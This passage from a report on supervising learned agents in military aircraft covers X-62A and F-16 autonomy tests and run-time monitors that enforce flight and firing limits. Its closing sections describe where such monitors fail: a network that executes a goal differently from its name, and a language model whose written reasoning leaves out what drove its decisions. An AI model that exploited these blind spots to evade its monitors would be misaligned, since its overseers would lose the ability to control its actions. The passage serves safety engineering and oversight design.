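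The 21 flights are good evidence that a test team can fly learned agents in a demanding task without an accident, but much weaker evidence of how often the agents would break a rule, because the sample is small and the published accounts don't include how often the agents came close to breaking one. The Air Force and DARPA declined to say how often the agents won, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety rules reduced the agents' fighting performance. In May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the X-62A during a mock engagement. FlightGlobal reports that neither the secretary nor the safety pilot touched the controls, and that a safety pilot is aboard on every flight.

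### The position in 2026

By 2026, the agents were making more use of data from the aircraft's own sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights, in which the agents used data from an infrared sensor pod to find their targets. This makes supervision harder, because enforcing a limit on separation depends on an accurate estimate of the other aircraft's position, and an infrared sensor can introduce errors that a position from a simulator can't. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the X-62A as following an agent's commands within limits that its users had chosen.

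Learned agents were no longer limited to a single unusual aircraft by July 2026, when DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 from the fleet, converted under a programme called VENOM. The tests had a "human on the loop", meaning a person who watches and can intervene but doesn't approve each action. The flights had only recently begun, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

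InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for X-62A flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, although the organisers had wanted only three. The aircraft is getting a better radar and more computing power, and it still flies with safety pilots.

The learned agents in these tests were supervised much more closely than TacAir-Soar was in 1997. Two pilots watched one agent in the X-62A dogfights, whereas one or two people watched up to 102 agents in the 1997 simulation. The difference has more to do with the consequences of a crash than with how the agents were made. The Air Force hopes to apply what it learns to uncrewed aircraft that accompany human pilots. These will have no safety pilot aboard, so the independent switch will have to be automatic or work over a radio link, which an enemy can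 jam.

### Limits that need the agent's goals

Guardrails could work with any pilot because its limits were about heights, positions and loads. Other limits are harder to check from outside:

| Limit | What a monitor has to know |
|---|---|
| stay within 4 g | the commanded load and how the aircraft responds |
| stay above 18,700 feet | height, speed, attitude and how quickly the aircraft can recover |
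| keep a set distance from other aircraft | both positions, and what the other aircraft may do next |
| never fire without permission | the firing command and whether permission is still in force |
| attack only hostile aircraft | whether the target really is hostile |
| don't abandon the mission to chase enemies | why the aircraft has left its route |

The first two limits are matters of physics. Separation is harder because the monitor controls only one of the aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding nearby aircraft to future work. Permission to fire isn't a physical quantity, but a monitor that receives the commander's decision as a signal can check it easily, provided every shot has to pass through one switch. Checking these limits doesn't require knowing what the agent is trying to do, so they suit a neural network as well as they suit TacAir-Soar.

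The limit on targets depends on identification. The computer knows the true identity of every aircraft, so a monitor could block every attack on a friendly one, but in training this would often be a mistake. Real pilots sometimes misidentify aircraft, and a simulated wingman that never does would teach trainees to be careless around it. Strand and colleagues' simulation keeps the true situation separate from what each aircraft perceives, so a monitor can apply the limit to what the agent has perceived, and a log can count the mistaken attacks for developers to study.

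Only the last limit in the table requires knowing the agent's goals. In the 1998 exercise, an agent that turned towards an enemy fighter might have been fighting its way to the target or neglecting the target for an easy kill, and the turn would have looked the same either way. A monitor like S-Assess could distinguish the two because the current goal is explicit in Soar. If the agent proposed "chase" as a step under "strike the airfield" and the constraint model had no such step, S-Assess would reject the proposal.

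For a network that only sets the stick and throttle, developers would have to replace the goal with something measurable, such as distance from the planned route. A 30-kilometre limit would stop most long chases, but it would also stop an aircraft that was escaping from a missile, and it would allow a pointless fight 20 kilometres from the route. No choice of distance would separate the good reasons for leaving the route from the bad ones.

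The other option is a policy that chooses from named goals and leaves the flying to conventional code, like the networks in the cattle-herding game. S-Assess needs only a list of proposals with scores, and such a network supplies one. If it gives "chase" a probability of 0.7, "strike" 0.2 and "return home" 0.1, the monitor can delete "chase" and rescale the rest to 0.67 and 0.33. This works as long as the names are accurate. If conventional code carries out "strike", a reviewer can read the code to see what the aircraft will do. If a second network carries it out, the monitor has checked only the name, and the aircraft may still chase a fighter.

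A language model that plays a commander usually writes out its purpose, but its written reasoning may omit what influenced the decision. A program can still check each order before the simulation carries it out, and reject any that sends a unit across a border or uses a weapon the commander isn't authorized to use. But judging whether an attack is proportionate, or whether a retreat is a feint, requires understanding the whole situation. Developers could give that task to a second language model, but the monitor would no longer be the simple, trusted component that makes run-time assurance attractive, and someone would have to validate its judgement too.
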